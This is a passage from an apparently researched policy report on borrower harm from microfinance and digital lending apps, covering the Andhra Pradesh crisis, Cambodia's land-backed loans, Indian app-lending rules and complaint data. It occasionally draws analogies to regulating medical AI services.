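Lenders that share their records with economists are also unlikely to be the worst in the market. Safaricom and Airtel are large companies with reputations to protect, and the Nigerian app charged no late fees. Some lending apps harass people over unpaid debts, but those people would appear in these samples only if they also borrowed from a cooperating lender.

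The studies are also too small to detect rare but severe harm. If 2% of people without access to a loan lost their homes, compared with 2.5% of people with access, a trial would need about 14,000 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The researchers in Nigeria surveyed 1,618 people in total. Likewise, a company testing a medical AI service on a few thousand patients could easily miss a rare but dangerous error.

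Following people for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. Damage to a credit record may matter only years later, when someone applies for a mortgage or a business loan. In Malawi, borrowers had avoided this damage because Airtel threatened to report defaulters to credit bureaus but told the researchers that it had never done so. If Airtel starts reporting them, the same default rate will do more harm.

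Many of the most vulnerable people are also missing from these studies. In Malawi, about 44,000 of the 590,000 customers scored for the relaunch qualified for a loan, so even those who narrowly missed out were among the lender's better prospects. The Kenyan sample came from the middle of the score range. Both lenders required at least six months of mobile money use, which excludes many of the poorest people. The Nigerian trial included applicants with low scores, but they needed a smartphone and a bank account, and three-quarters of the people surveyed were men.

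Digital loans have also become larger since these studies. *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit*, Carboni's 2026 report for the mobile industry body GSMA, describes a Rwandan product that lends existing customers up to $340 for 30 days at a fee of 9%. A borrower who takes the full amount owes about $31 in fees after a month, and another 9% of the balance if the loan is late. Results from loans of a few dollars are weak evidence of whether a poor household could absorb charges of that size.

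Above all, these researchers tested access to a loan, and the same laws covered borrowers and non-borrowers. The Nigerian app did suspend its credit score check, but that check exists mainly to protect the lender's money. The phone lesson in Malawi and the accidental delay in Mexico come closest to testing a legal safeguard, but neither was a legal requirement.

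## What microfinance crises show

Most trials of small loans follow the customers of one lender for a year or two. They can't show what happens when many lenders expand in the same villages at once, as they did in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh before 2010. In October 2010, after reports of abusive debt collection and suicides, the state government intervened and the market collapsed.

### How lending grew in Andhra Pradesh

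Indian banks must direct part of their lending to "priority sectors" such as farming and small business, and loans to microfinance companies counted towards the target. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Sub-Committee of the Central Board of Directors* (2011), by a committee under the accountant Y.H. Malegam, found that microfinance companies got over 75% of their money from banks and other financial institutions. The central bank helped the sector in order to promote financial inclusion, and a decade later it wrote that it had given the sector "every possible support".

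The companies had to register with the central bank, which had issued general guidelines on fair practice in 2006. But the bank had no separate category or rules for lenders to the poor. A loan counted as bad only once a payment was 180 days overdue, so a borrower who paid weekly could miss 24 instalments before then. The companies benefited from a gap in the law and from a policy that made it easier for them to raise money, but nobody had waived a safeguard for them.

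Between March 2007 and March 2010, the number of loan accounts at Indian microfinance institutions rose from about 10 million to 26.7 million. The amount outstanding rose almost fivefold, from about 38 billion rupees to 183 billion (roughly $4 billion). By some accounts, 30% of this lending was in Andhra Pradesh.

The state also had a large programme of self-help groups, in which 10 to 20 women save together and borrow from banks. These groups accounted for more debt than the private companies, according to CGAP's *Andhra Pradesh 2010*. The state government complained that the companies were poaching their members. The Malegam committee didn't examine this in depth, but it found considerable evidence that people were borrowing from several lenders at once. It also cited a 2010 survey in the state on how people used loans from the companies' borrower groups. About 26% went towards earning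 an income, and 25% towards repaying old debts.

The largest company, SKS Microfinance, became a for-profit business in 2005 and raised $350 million on the stock market in August 2010. Associated Press' *Lender's own probe links it to suicides* describes a sales drive in the months before SKS filed for the listing. Loan officers could win televisions, gold coins and other prizes worth up to ten times their monthly salary for signing up new borrowers. One officer formed 273 borrower groups in a month, although the company's training rules set a maximum of 36. Current and former employees said they no longer had time to check what borrowers owned or how they used the money. SKS was also selling more of its loans to banks, which bore most of the loss if borrowers defaulted.

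*The Andhra Pradesh Crisis* (2010) describes three earlier confrontations that served as warnings, including one in which the head of Krishna district's administration closed 50 microfinance offices.

### Coercion and suicides

Microfinance companies typically lent to women in groups whose members guaranteed one another's loans. If one woman missed a payment, the others couldn't get new loans. This kept repayment rates close to 100%, which investors and banks took as a sign of health. But it also gave a struggling borrower's neighbours a reason to turn on her. To limit coercion, SKS required its officers to collect payments in public. As debts grew, some officers began going door to door instead.

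The evidence of coercion is fairly strong. Two investigations found that SKS staff had verbally abused borrowers, forced them to pawn belongings and organised sit-ins outside their homes to shame them. The companies' trade association commissioned one of the investigations. A letter and other records that the Associated Press saw show that SKS commissioned the other, though SKS denies having commissioned an independent inquiry. The Malegam committee received many similar complaints about the industry but did not seek evidence of how common the abuse was.

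It is much harder to establish how many suicides the lenders contributed to. The state government compiled media reports of more than 200 suicides among indebted residents in late 2010, and the authorities investigated 76 cases. The trade association's investigator looked into 44 deaths among customers of various companies and told SKS that its staff were clearly involved in four. The second investigation held SKS staff directly or indirectly responsible for at least seven deaths, including two of those four. Between them, the two investigations linked SKS to at least nine deaths.

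SKS denied responsibility for all of them. Its internal audits had cleared its staff, and it told the Associated Press in 2012 that courts had acquitted employees in two cases and that one criminal case was still open. In a follow-up report, Kinetz (2012) noted that three of the cases highlighted in the two investigations were missing from the state's list of 76, so that list was also incomplete.

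Interviews with bereaved families and neighbours can establish that harassment came before a death and may have contributed to it. They can't show whether microfinance raised the suicide rate, because tens of thousands of poor Indians kill themselves every year, often while in debt. *AP on AP* (Center for Global Development, 2012) roughly estimates a dozen deaths linked to SKS among some six million borrowers, and notes that access to credit may also have prevented some suicides. But those borrowers lived all over India, so the rate in Andhra Pradesh was presumably higher than the national figure implies. None of the trials of small loans could have detected a rate that low. People learned of these deaths only because families, journalists and officials reported them.

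### The ordinance and its effects elsewhere

On 15 October 2010, the state issued an emergency ordinance. According to *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit* (Breza and Kinnan, 2018), microfinance companies had to stop operating until they had registered with each district, collect payments only in public places, and stop lending to members of self-help groups. The ordinance also capped interest at 100%, although the companies were charging around 30%.

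The ordinance's stated aim was to protect women from exploitation. Critics suspected that the state wanted to protect its own lending programme from competition and win votes from people in debt. Breza and Kinnan report that many academics and policy experts agree. The ordinance placed no limits on moneylenders, who were also accused of coercion. Still, the state may have had political motives and also been responding to real abuse.

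Nearly all microfinance borrowers in the state stopped repaying. *Microfinance in India* (2011), a paper hostile to the state's actions, reports that new lending there fell from $1.13 billion to $1.9 million. Banks then largely refused to make new loans to microfinance companies anywhere in India.

Breza and Kinnan realised that the crisis created a natural experiment in other states. Lenders with many loans in Andhra Pradesh suffered heavy losses and had to cut their lending elsewhere, while lenders with none there were much less affected. Households in two similar districts, both far from the crisis, could therefore face very different cuts in credit because different lenders served them.

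The researchers collected records from 25 lenders and calculated each district's exposure to Andhra Pradesh through its lenders. If two companies each made half the loans in a district, and one had 40% of its loans in Andhra Pradesh while the other had none, the district's exposure was 20%. They then used national surveys of rural households to compare changes between 2010 and 2012 in districts with more and less exposure. They adjusted for earlier lending, wages, spending and distance from Andhra Pradesh, and excluded the state from the comparison. Districts with more and less exposure had followed similar trends before the crisis. Borrowers outside the state kept repaying, so the shock came from lenders.

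| Outcome for rural households | Estimated effect of exposure |
|---|---|
| Outstanding microcredit per household | Down 1,297 rupees, or roughly half |
| Daily wage for casual work | Down 6.4 rupees, or about 4% |
| Household wage earnings | Down 86 rupees a week, or about 10% |
| Household spending | Down 151 rupees a month for each standard deviation of exposure |

The first three rows compare districts with an exposed lender to districts without one. The last row uses a different scale because the researchers report the spending result by degree of exposure.

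The cut in credit also affected people who had never borrowed. A family that can't get a loan may put off repairing its house, so a local builder loses work and spends less at the shops. Breza and Kinnan estimate that each rupee of lost credit reduced annual spending by about 2.9 rupees. This figure is approximate because the lenders that shared data made up only about 18% of the market and the best measure of household borrowing came from a single survey in 2012. The researchers found no significant effect on the share of households below the poverty line, and no fall in wages or spending in urban areas near state capitals.

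These effects are much larger than the average effects of microcredit in randomised trials. One reason is that a trial rarely changes the credit supply of a whole district. Another is that losing credit may hurt more than gaining it helps, particularly for someone who has planned around the next loan. The study measures the effects of sudden withdrawal. It doesn't show whether these districts would have been poorer if microfinance had never arrived, or whether borrowers in Andhra Pradesh, who lost access to new loans but stopped repaying their old ones, ended up better or worse off.

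The results are evidence against abrupt bans, because much of the harm fell on people in other states whom the ordinance was never meant to affect. They are also evidence against the lax growth that came before the ordinance, because the companies had grown large on money from the same banks, and this spread one state's crisis across the country.

Withdrawing an AI service wouldn't depress local wages in this way, but it could still leave people worse off than if the service had never existed. Suppose patients come to rely on automatic prescription renewals, and local clinics cut the hours they set aside for handling renewals. If the state then suddenly ended the exemption, some patients might run out of medicine before the clinics could adjust.

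### India's new rules

The Malegam committee reported in January 2011. It recommended a separate legal category for microfinance companies, with these limits:

- No borrower should owe more than 25,000 rupees (about $550) in total.
- No more than two companies should lend to the same person.
- Interest on any loan should not exceed 24% a year, and a large lender's average rate should be no more than 10 percentage points above its own cost of borrowing (12 points for a small lender).
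- Staff should collect payments from the group at a central place, never at a borrower's home or workplace.

The committee also wanted a shared credit register, and proposed that a company which broke the debt limits should have to wait for its money until the borrower had repaid all earlier loans. This would give lenders a reason to find out what a customer already owes. The committee chose to keep microfinance's priority-sector status, which had helped the lenders grow, but to deny it to any company that broke the rules.

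The price cap was the most debatable part. Nine large lenders had charged an average of about 37%, and their costs alone, at about 29% of their loans, were well above the proposed cap. The Reserve Bank of India committee argued that current borrowers shouldn't have to pay for rapid expansion, and that costs would fall as lenders grew. It acknowledged that a cap could lead lenders to favour larger loans.

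The central bank adopted a looser version in December 2011, with a 26% cap on interest, a total debt limit of 50,000 rupees and the two-lender rule. According to Breza and Kinnan, microfinance lending began to recover in 2013, after the central bank took over full regulation of the companies. The recovery suggests that lenders could operate under the rules, and perhaps that banks found them reassuring, but it does not show that borrowers were safer. The limits also applied only to specialised microfinance companies, while banks, which were exempt, took a growing share of the market.

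In April 2022, the central bank replaced these limits with rules for all the lenders it regulates. The new rules let lenders set their own interest rates and dropped the two-lender rule, but capped a household's repayments on all its loans at half its income.

By 2024, many borrowers were falling behind again. In October of that year, the central bank temporarily barred four lenders, two of them microfinance companies, from making new loans. It cited excessive prices and failures to assess households' incomes and existing debts. The industry's own association limited each borrower to four lenders, and later to three. Total microfinance lending shrank by more than a tenth in the year to March 2025.

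In February 2025, after new reports of harassment and suicides, the state of Karnataka issued an ordinance that set prison terms of up to ten years for coercive collection and cancelled debts to unlicensed lenders. Tamil Nadu passed a similar law later that year. Karnataka exempted lenders regulated by the central bank, which avoided a blanket shutdown like the one in 2010. Repayments to those lenders still fell, perhaps because borrowers did not know which debts the ordinance covered.

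It is unclear whether relaxing the rules in 2022 caused the trouble in 2024. The timing fits, and borrowing from several lenders was again part of the problem. But the new rules were stricter for banks in some respects, and they took effect across the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Extreme heat and local campaigns for debt relief also hurt repayment in some areas.

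### Cambodia

Cambodia had more safeguards on paper than Andhra Pradesh did in 2010. It had a credit bureau, a cap on interest rates and guidelines on responsible lending, and its regulations barred local officials from promoting loans or demanding repayment.

But lending still grew very fast. The number of borrowers rose from about 378,000 in 2005 to 1.47 million in 2024, and lenders moved from group loans without collateral to individual loans secured on land. CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025) reports an average loan of $409 in 2006 and $4,578 in 2023. The average loan thus rose from 67% to 188% of the country's economic output per person.

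The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, had invested in Cambodian microfinance for years. IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) lists the interest rate cap among the reasons loans became larger, along with rising land prices and competition. The Malegam committee had warned about this side effect in India.

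Taking land as collateral shifts the loss on a bad loan from the lender to the borrower. In Andhra Pradesh, the lenders lost their money when borrowers stopped repaying. In Cambodia, a borrower who can't repay from income may sell a field, and the lender will record the loan as repaid in full. Low default rates are therefore weak evidence that borrowers can afford their debts.

Estimates of the damage vary. A study covered by The Diplomat (2022) found that child labour and migration because of debt were generally rare, but that people often ate less to repay. Human Rights Watch's *Debt Traps* (2025) documents lenders relying on the value of land held by Indigenous borrowers in the northeast, even though the borrowers' incomes were too low for the payments. The IFC, however, cites a 2019 World Bank study which found that the growth of microcredit had benefited household finances and welfare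 overall.

In February 2022, two Cambodian human rights groups complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), the office that investigates complaints about the IFC's projects. They acted for borrowers from six lenders in which the IFC had invested directly or through funds. The investigation covered 18 borrowers, and CAO summarised what they reported:

- Fifteen had lost income after selling land or other productive assets to repay debts.
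- Ten had taken children out of school, and all of those children went to work.
- Six had cut the quality or quantity of family meals.
- Seventeen said that lenders' staff had threatened them, for instance with the police or the loss of their homes.

These 18 people came forward because they had been harmed, so their experiences can't show how common such harm is among 1.47 million borrowers. CAO said it was not judging the sector as a whole, but it found that the 18 people's accounts matched a pattern in many earlier studies.

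CAO mainly criticized the IFC itself for not applying its policy on social and environmental harm to microfinance borrowers, even though the policy commits it to protecting vulnerable people. The IFC argued that the policy covers workers and surrounding communities, and that it dealt with lending practices separately, through its standards for responsible finance. CAO replied that nothing in the policy excludes borrowers. It also found that the IFC's separate checks focused on lenders' written policies before an investment and rarely involved talking to borrowers. The IFC says it continues to monitor lenders after investing, through annual visits and interviews with managers and staff.

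The IFC case is one of the clearer examples of how seeing people as beneficiaries can weaken a safeguard. Because the IFC saw borrowers as the people its investments helped, it had no process under its harm policy for checking whether the loans might hurt them. Officials could make the same mistake with a medical AI system if they count rural patients as beneficiaries and never assess the risks to them.

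The IFC accepted that the hardships were serious but concluded that no single loan was to blame, because all 18 people had also borrowed from lenders outside its portfolio, some had suffered droughts or floods, and the pandemic had damaged the whole economy. It also said that none of the six lenders had seized the complainants' land or taken part in selling it. But the borrowers told CAO that they had sold under pressure, or because they feared that the lender would auction the land for less than it was worth, so the threat of seizure could have led to sales even if no lender seized land.

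The lenders have said little publicly about the complaint. When it became public, VOD, a Cambodian news outlet, contacted the heads of all six lenders, but only the head of Acleda spoke to its reporter. One lender later defended the use of local officials in debt cases, saying that mediating disputes is part of their role. The IFC pointed out that the lenders couldn't check their loan files or staff conduct because the complainants had stayed anonymous. The complainants had asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals.

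On 23 June 2026, the IFC's board approved a plan that includes help for the 18 borrowers, training for lenders and support for a national complaints centre. CAO's *Cambodia* records that the borrowers' cases will go through the lenders' own complaint systems, with support from an independent consultant, and that CAO will monitor the help the borrowers receive. Borrowers had told CAO that lenders sometimes used those systems to intimidate them. More than four years after the complaint, the IFC still maintains that its harm policy doesn't cover microfinance borrowers, and the dispute remains unsettled.

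### Is fast growth under light supervision the cause?

Bosnia and Nicaragua partly fit the pattern. In both countries, microfinance grew quickly in the mid-2000s under weak supervision, and many people borrowed from several lenders. Defaults in Bosnia rose sharply when the global recession hit. In Nicaragua, a movement of borrowers began refusing to repay in 2008, with encouragement from President Daniel Ortega.

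Politicians played a large part in the repayment crises in both Nicaragua and Andhra Pradesh. Debts that people couldn't afford made the lenders unpopular, but scattered missed payments became mass default only after a political signal. Cambodia had no such signal, and its borrowers risked losing their land, so repayment didn't collapse despite years of reported hardship. The number of repayment crises is therefore a poor measure of harm to borrowers.

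Fast growth does not always end in a crisis. In Bangladesh, microfinance had reached tens of millions of people by 2008, many of whom borrowed from more than one lender, and the microfinance regulator was only about two years old. The largest lenders slowed their own expansion, and no national wave of defaults followed. Peru also had intense competition for small borrowers, but it had an active financial supervisor and credit bureaus that let lenders see most of an applicant's debts.

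Fast growth and multiple borrowing look like warning signs in all of these countries, but the evidence on supervision is less clear. Cambodia had many of the right rules and enforced them poorly, while Bangladesh avoided a crisis largely because its lenders showed restraint. A regulator can't count on such restraint from companies that are about to sell shares to the public, as SKS was.

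## What complaints, audits and investigations show about lending apps

Microfinance companies in Andhra Pradesh could pressure a borrower through her neighbours, who had guaranteed her loan. Lending apps don't use borrower groups, but some use the contact list on the borrower's phone for the same purpose. Trials of digital credit found no harm to the average borrower but probably did not include the worst lenders. The evidence about those lenders comes mostly from complaints, regulators' inquiries, audits of apps and the files of debt counsellors, and much of it is from India.

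### How the abuse works

The abuse usually starts with permissions. Someone who needs money installs an app, which asks to read the phone's contacts, photos, messages and call log. People in a hurry tend to agree. The app can then copy the data to the lender's servers, and deleting the app later doesn't erase those copies.

Software then approves the loan, often within minutes. The lender deducts a fee before paying out, so the borrower receives less than they owe. *Digital Credit Without Limits* (Agarwal 2026), a study for the Mumbai non-profit Moneylife Foundation, gives the example of a 10,000-rupee loan (about $106) for 30 days, with a 15% fee and interest of 3% a month. The borrower receives 8,500 rupees and must repay 10,300. The advertised rate is 36% a year, but the borrower pays 1,800 rupees to borrow 8,500, which is about 258% a year.

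Many instant loans fall due after only 7 to 14 days, according to Business Today, and a borrower who can't pay may turn to another app. If the borrower in Agarwal's example refinances the whole debt every month on the same terms, they must borrow about 12,100 rupees to receive 10,300 after the fee, and a month later they owe about 12,500. Even without late fees, the debt is about 26,900 rupees after six months and about 85,000 after a year, although the borrower has had only 8,500 rupees to spend.

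In the last step, collection, agents call and message the borrower, then contact relatives, friends and colleagues from the copied list and name the borrower as a defaulter. Some threaten to circulate doctored photos. One man told Moneylife Foundation that after he had fully repaid a few small loans from illegal apps, the operators put more money into his bank account without asking and demanded it back with threats. He borrowed from other apps to pay them. His credit record eventually listed 522 accounts with 64 lenders. Agarwal treats his story as unverified testimony.

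Only some of these steps depend on automated scoring or AI.

| Step | Role of automated scoring or AI |
|---|---|
| Finding borrowers | Large: advertising systems infer who wants credit, and apps time their prompts to a user's behaviour |
| Copying contacts and photos | None needed: ordinary software can do it once the user grants permission |
| Approving the loan | Often large, though a careless lender may check very little |
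| Setting fees and short terms | Little: these are mainly business decisions |
| Refinancing through other apps | Some: credit enquiries and online activity trigger new offers |
| Threats and shaming | Little: agents mostly do this by phone and message |

Accurate credit scoring doesn't necessarily protect borrowers. A model that predicts repayment will give a good score to someone who repays by skipping meals, by borrowing from another app, or because an agent has threatened to call their employer. Lenders are open about their scoring. In a report by the credit bureau CRIF High Mark (2026), the head of the Indian lending app Kissht wrote that the company uses "richer data and stronger models" to make accurate decisions.

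Lenders may reach people through the advertising systems before those people have chosen a lender. When a member of Agarwal's research team searched online for a 25,000-rupee loan, she received three calls within the hour, and several lending apps soon appeared in her social media feed. One person's experience can't show how often this happens.

### The 2021 working group and the legal gap

In January 2021, after a spate of reports about small online lenders, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) set up a working group on digital lending. The RBI's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* found that about 1,100 lending apps were available to Indian Android users that January and February, across more than 80 app stores. The group classed about 600 as illegal.

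This count of apps doesn't show how many people borrowed from illegal lenders. One app may have a million customers and another none, and an operator can publish the same product under several names.

The group also looked at complaints about lending apps. The RBI's public portal received about 2,562 between January 2020 and March 2021. Most concerned apps run by companies or individuals that the RBI didn't regulate. Another large share concerned apps that worked with licensed non-bank lenders, especially small ones.

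More than 35% of these complaints arrived in December 2020. On 23 December, the RBI issued a press release warning people about unauthorised apps and telling them where to complain. Complaints rose after the release and then declined from January. Abuse may have peaked in December, but the publicity probably accounts for much of the rise. Judging the warning by these figures would therefore make it seem that abuse increased after it, even though it was meant to protect borrowers.

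One gap in Indian law was that a company had to register with the RBI as a non-bank lender only if financial assets made up more than half of its total assets and produced more than half of its income. A retailer with 30% of its assets in loans could therefore lend without registering, although company law and state moneylending laws might still apply.

The other gap was that the RBI could regulate intermediaries only through the lenders it supervised. A technology company could run the app, find customers, help score them and collect debts while a licensed lender supplied the money. The same problem could arise in health care if a clinic used another company's AI system and the health regulator had authority only over the clinic.

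These looser arrangements also helped the market grow. Digital lending by the banks and non-bank lenders in the working group's survey rose about twelvefold between 2017 and 2020, to 1.42 trillion rupees. The group attributed the prominence of non-bank lenders to their more flexible rules. Loans of less than 30 days made up 37.5% of non-bank lenders' digital lending, compared with 0.7% for banks. The lighter rules widened access to credit, but much of it was short-term credit, which borrowers find easiest to roll over into new debt.

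### The rules of 2022 and 2025

The RBI issued its first full set of guidelines on digital lending in September 2022. In May 2025 it combined them with later rules in the *Reserve Bank of India (Digital Lending) Directions, 2025*. The Directions made the licensed lender "fully responsible and liable" for everything its intermediaries do. The RBI could now hold a lender to account for an app's conduct, even though it still didn't license the app company.

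The directions also dealt with several steps in the abuse:

- Apps must not read a phone's contacts, call logs, files or media. They may use the camera, microphone or location once, with consent, to sign up a customer.
- Lenders must state the full annual cost of a loan, including fees.
- The money must go straight to the borrower's bank account, and repayments must go straight to the lender.
- Lenders must record each borrower's age, occupation and income, and report every loan to the credit bureaus.

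The 2025 directions weakened one protection. The 2022 guidelines gave borrowers at least three days to cancel a loan of a week or longer, but the new minimum is one day. A borrower who cancels repays the principal and interest for the days used, and the lender may keep a processing fee. A 15% fee could make cancelling expensive.

The requirement to record income also gives borrowers limited protection. The lender must collect the information and use it to assess the borrower, but the directions set no level of debt at which it must refuse a loan. A lender could record that an applicant earns 12,000 rupees a month, approve a loan the applicant can't afford, and arguably still comply.

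Since mid-2025, the RBI has published a directory of apps so that borrowers can check whether an app works with the licensed lender it claims to. Lenders supply the entries, which the RBI says it publishes "as is", without further checks (RBI, 2025). A compliance officer at each lender must certify that its apps follow the rules. The directory can help borrowers spot a fraudster who invents a link to a bank, but it doesn't show what the RBI thinks of an app's prices or debt collectors. A lender could also leave out an app it doesn't want to disclose.

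The RBI later withdrew the 2025 document while reorganising its rulebook by type of lender. Its draft for non-bank lenders kept the same definition of digital lending.

### Where the costly loans came from

Licensed lenders often object that they are blamed for what illegal apps do. The 2021 complaints partly support them, because most were about lenders the RBI did not regulate. Business Today also links annual interest rates of 200% to 700% to unregulated apps. Finding and removing illegal operators would address much of this, but they are not the whole problem.

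Agarwal's study suggests that registered lenders also charge very high rates. The lenders in Moneylife Foundation's case files were registered with the RBI or worked for a company that was. Some of their loans cost 1% a day, or 365% a year before compounding. Agarwal also cites an investigation by the business outlet The Ken, which found licensed lenders charging annual rates of 600% or more with their boards' approval. One board's policy listed the company's own borrowing costs at up to 120% a year, although its audited finance costs were about 2%.

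They could do this because the RBI sets no maximum price for these loans. Its code of conduct forbids "excessive" interest but gives no figure. The RBI can still act against individual lenders, as it did against four in October 2024.

In 11 of the 13 cases with complete figures, the borrower's monthly repayments were higher than their monthly income. Median repayments were about twice the borrower's income. One contract worker in a household of 13 earned 12,000 rupees a month and had six app loans with repayments of 46,700 rupees a month. The whole family earned 22,000.

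These 13 people had asked a charity for help with their debts, so their cases can't show how often licensed lending ends this way. Their incomes are also self-reported. But a few well-documented cases are enough to refute the claim that only illegal apps charge such rates.

Agarwal describes every loan in the cases as lawful. This is probably right about the price but too generous about disclosure and complaint handling. Of 110 lending apps the study examined, 24 disclosed no interest rate and 20 named no officer to handle complaints, although the rules require both. Some lenders also left processing fees out of the rate they quoted. Advertising 36% a year while charging 258% can break the law even if the higher rate is legal.

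The audit counts each app once, so the share of borrowers who saw no rate could be higher or lower than the 22% of apps (24 of 110) that showed none. Borrowers also couldn't recall or produce a rate for about a third of the 108 app loans in the case files, but people in severe debt may have forgotten or lost it.

The market is so large that even a low rate of harm would affect many people. According to industry figures in Agarwal's study, non-bank lenders that work mainly through apps made 132 million loans in the year to March 2026. That was 77% of all personal loans by number but 19% by value. IANS's *India's digital NBFC personal loan book grows 28 pc* (2026) reports that the amount outstanding reached 1.54 trillion rupees (about $16 billion) in June 2026, up about 28% in a year.

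The share of this lending at least 90 days overdue fell from 3.3% to 1.4% in the two years to March 2026. This may reflect better lending, but borrowers who repay one app with money from another also keep the figure low. ThePrint's *Lending apps are a debt trap for Indian consumers* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion piece, argues that the business model relies on this refinancing. The case files show that borrowers do refinance this way, but the article gives no figure for how much of the lending depends on it.

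An investor in the sector told Moneylife Foundation that large digital lenders had cut their rates and lengthened their loans under pressure from the RBI, and that the worst practices were now concentrated among several thousand small lenders. The foundation couldn't verify the large lenders' claims, but the pattern is plausible, since the small companies fall below the threshold for regular inspection. If the investor is right, the industry's complaint is fair for some licensed lenders, but a borrower still learns little about a lender from its licence alone.

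### What the 72% figure measures

In 2026, several Indian outlets reported that 72% of distressed borrowers had faced harassment by debt collectors. The figure comes from a survey by Expert Panel, a company that specialises in loan default and harassment cases, according to Deccan Herald. FinTech BizNews' *85% Distressed Borrowers Pay 40% Income To EMIs* (2026) gives the results in more detail. Expert Panel surveyed 10,000 financially distressed borrowers across India between June and December 2025.

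| Experience | Share of distressed borrowers |
|---|---|
| Some form of harassment | 72% |
| Threats or warnings by text or WhatsApp | 70% |
| Frequent calls, often abusive | 67% |
| Agents contacted parents or other references | 22% |
| Agents involved their workplace or employer | 12% |
| Visits at home or work | 11% |
| Threats of legal action | 8% |

The survey covered personal loans and "buy now, pay later" credit as well as lending apps, so some of the harassment may have come from collectors working for banks. "Harassment" also covers a wide range of conduct. A lawful text message about a missed payment might count as a warning, while a threat to tell someone's employer is much more serious.

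The bigger problem is that the sample may over-represent people who have been harassed. Expert Panel's announcement describes no sampling method. The company sells help to people being harassed by debt collectors, and Entrepreneur India's *Recovery Agent Harassment in India* draws on what borrowers said in counselling sessions. If many respondents were clients, a high figure is almost inevitable, however large the sample.

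Suppose 50,000 of a million borrowers are in distress. If 72% of them face harassment, that is 36,000 people, or 3.6% of all borrowers. But if harassed borrowers are much more likely to enter the survey and the true share is 30%, the number is 15,000, or 1.5%. Even the lower figure would be serious in a market this size. The survey is good evidence that harassment continued three years after the 2022 guidelines, but it can't show how common harassment was or whether it had become rarer.

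Official complaint totals don't give the missing rate either, because nobody knows what share of harassed borrowers complain. The RBI received nearly 13,000 complaints about harassment by lending apps and recovery agents between April 2021 and November 2022. Outlook Money takes this figure as clear evidence of a systemic problem, and a lender could cite it as evidence that complaints are extremely rare, since app-based lenders made about 71 million loans in the year to March 2023 alone, but neither reading is safe.

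Comparisons over time can also mislead. Entrepreneur India compares the 13,000 complaints with more than 85,000 in the year to March 2024 and describes a sharp rise. The later figure appears to cover complaints about loans in general, so most of the increase may come from counting more kinds of complaint. The number of people at risk also changes. The Centre for Financial Accountability's *To undo the deadly noose of loan apps* cites surveys in which the share of respondents using instant loan apps fell from 14% in 2020–22 to 9% later. If complaints had fallen by a third over the same period, the risk to each user might not have changed.

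### Kenya and Nigeria

Many Nigerian lending apps, like Kenya's phone-based lenders, started without approval from a national regulator. Some of the Nigerian apps had a state moneylender's licence, and some had no licence. Officials in both countries used data protection law against abusive debt collection.

In August 2021, Nigeria's information technology agency fined Soko Lending 10 million naira (about $24,000) for privacy violations, after a complaint that the company had sent messages to a borrower's contacts. Nigeria's consumer protection commission introduced a registration scheme for digital lenders the next year. In September 2023, 18 months after Kenya's licensing rules took effect, the country's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran two lending apps, nearly 3 million shillings (about $20,000). The company had used contact details obtained from third parties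 to send threatening messages.

The Nigerian case shows that a general privacy law can apply to a lender before any lending rule does, so an app without a lending licence can still be subject to safeguards. But the fines were small. A lender that earns $2 per loan would recover $20,000 from 10,000 loans, which is not many for a popular app.

Neither fine shows whether licensing reduced harassment, and simply comparing the number of complaints before and after licensing wouldn't show it either. Complaints may rise even as lenders behave better, because licensing gives borrowers somewhere to complain. They may also fall because the worst lenders have moved to unlicensed apps, whose customers see no point in complaining. Kenya's central bank has also licensed lenders gradually, so there is no single date when the market became supervised.

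A survey can at least include people who never complain. Interviewers for GSMA's *Financial Health Report 2024* (2024) phoned more than 500 borrowers in each of five countries, including Kenya and India. GSMA's *Does digital credit lead to over-indebtedness?* reports that repayments took 34% of monthly household income in Kenya and 15% in India. In all five countries, people with digital loans were more likely to be behind on a debt.

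The digital loans may not have caused the arrears, because people already in financial trouble may turn to apps after other lenders refuse them. The comparison is also very weak for India, where only 2% of the borrowers, or roughly ten people in a sample of about 500, had taken a digital loan. In Kenya the share was 54%, so the link there is more credible, though its cause is still unclear.

### App stores and blocked apps

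App stores can act faster than regulators because they control how most people install software. Google has barred personal loan apps from reading users' contacts and photos since May 2023. In principle, the rule removes lenders' main way of shaming borrowers, whether or not the lender is licensed.

Some apps still got through. The Week's *Quick loans, hidden trap* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Indian officials asked Google to take down five loan apps. Free Press Journal's *I4C Orders Google To Remove 3 Malicious Loan Apps Over Data Theft* names three that allegedly accessed contacts, photo galleries and identity details. Mehta's *Centre Blocks 3,718 Fraudulent Apps, Saves ₹11,158 Crore From Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that the government had blocked 3,718 apps by the end of June 2026, but that total includes apps used for other kinds of fraud.

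These removals show that the store's checks are imperfect, but not how many abusive apps the rule kept out or how many operators gave up. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to know how often borrowers faced harassment before and after May 2023, and preferably compare them with borrowers whose apps came from stores without the rule. Counting removals is a poor substitute, because an operator who republishes one app under ten names could account for ten removals.

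### Missing rules, weak enforcement or loopholes

If a lack of rules caused the harm, the harm should have fallen once the RBI wrote some. A lack of rules fits the early period fairly well. Before 2022, India had no dedicated rules for lending apps, and Kenya had no licensing system for phone lenders. It still fits the price of Indian loans and how many a person can hold, since the RBI limits neither for app-based lenders.

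It fits harassment much less well. India's rules already barred agents from using threats, calling before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m., and telling a borrower's family or employer about a debt. Yet people in the Expert Panel survey reported all of these practices in 2025. Even if the survey greatly exaggerates how common they are, the rules didn't stop them.

Weak enforcement is the better explanation. Agarwal notes that the RBI's ombudsman, who can order a lender to put things right, handles complaints about this type of non-bank lender only if it has assets of at least 50 billion rupees (about $530 million). Complaints about smaller lenders go to another office, which can caution a lender but can't order it to compensate anyone. In one case, that office found that a small lender had broken the conduct rules, told it to follow them, and closed the file. Borrowers therefore have a weaker remedy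 against small lenders, even though the worst practices may be concentrated among them.

The loophole explanation applies to partnerships between apps and licensed lenders. An app company can promise to cover a licensed lender's losses, which gives the lender less reason to turn away people who can't repay. If the promise covered every loss, the app company would in effect be lending on someone else's licence. Since 2023 the RBI has capped these guarantees at 5% of a loan portfolio, so if 10% of the money is lost, the lender bears at least half the loss. This should make lenders more careful, unless fees are high enough to cover the defaults.

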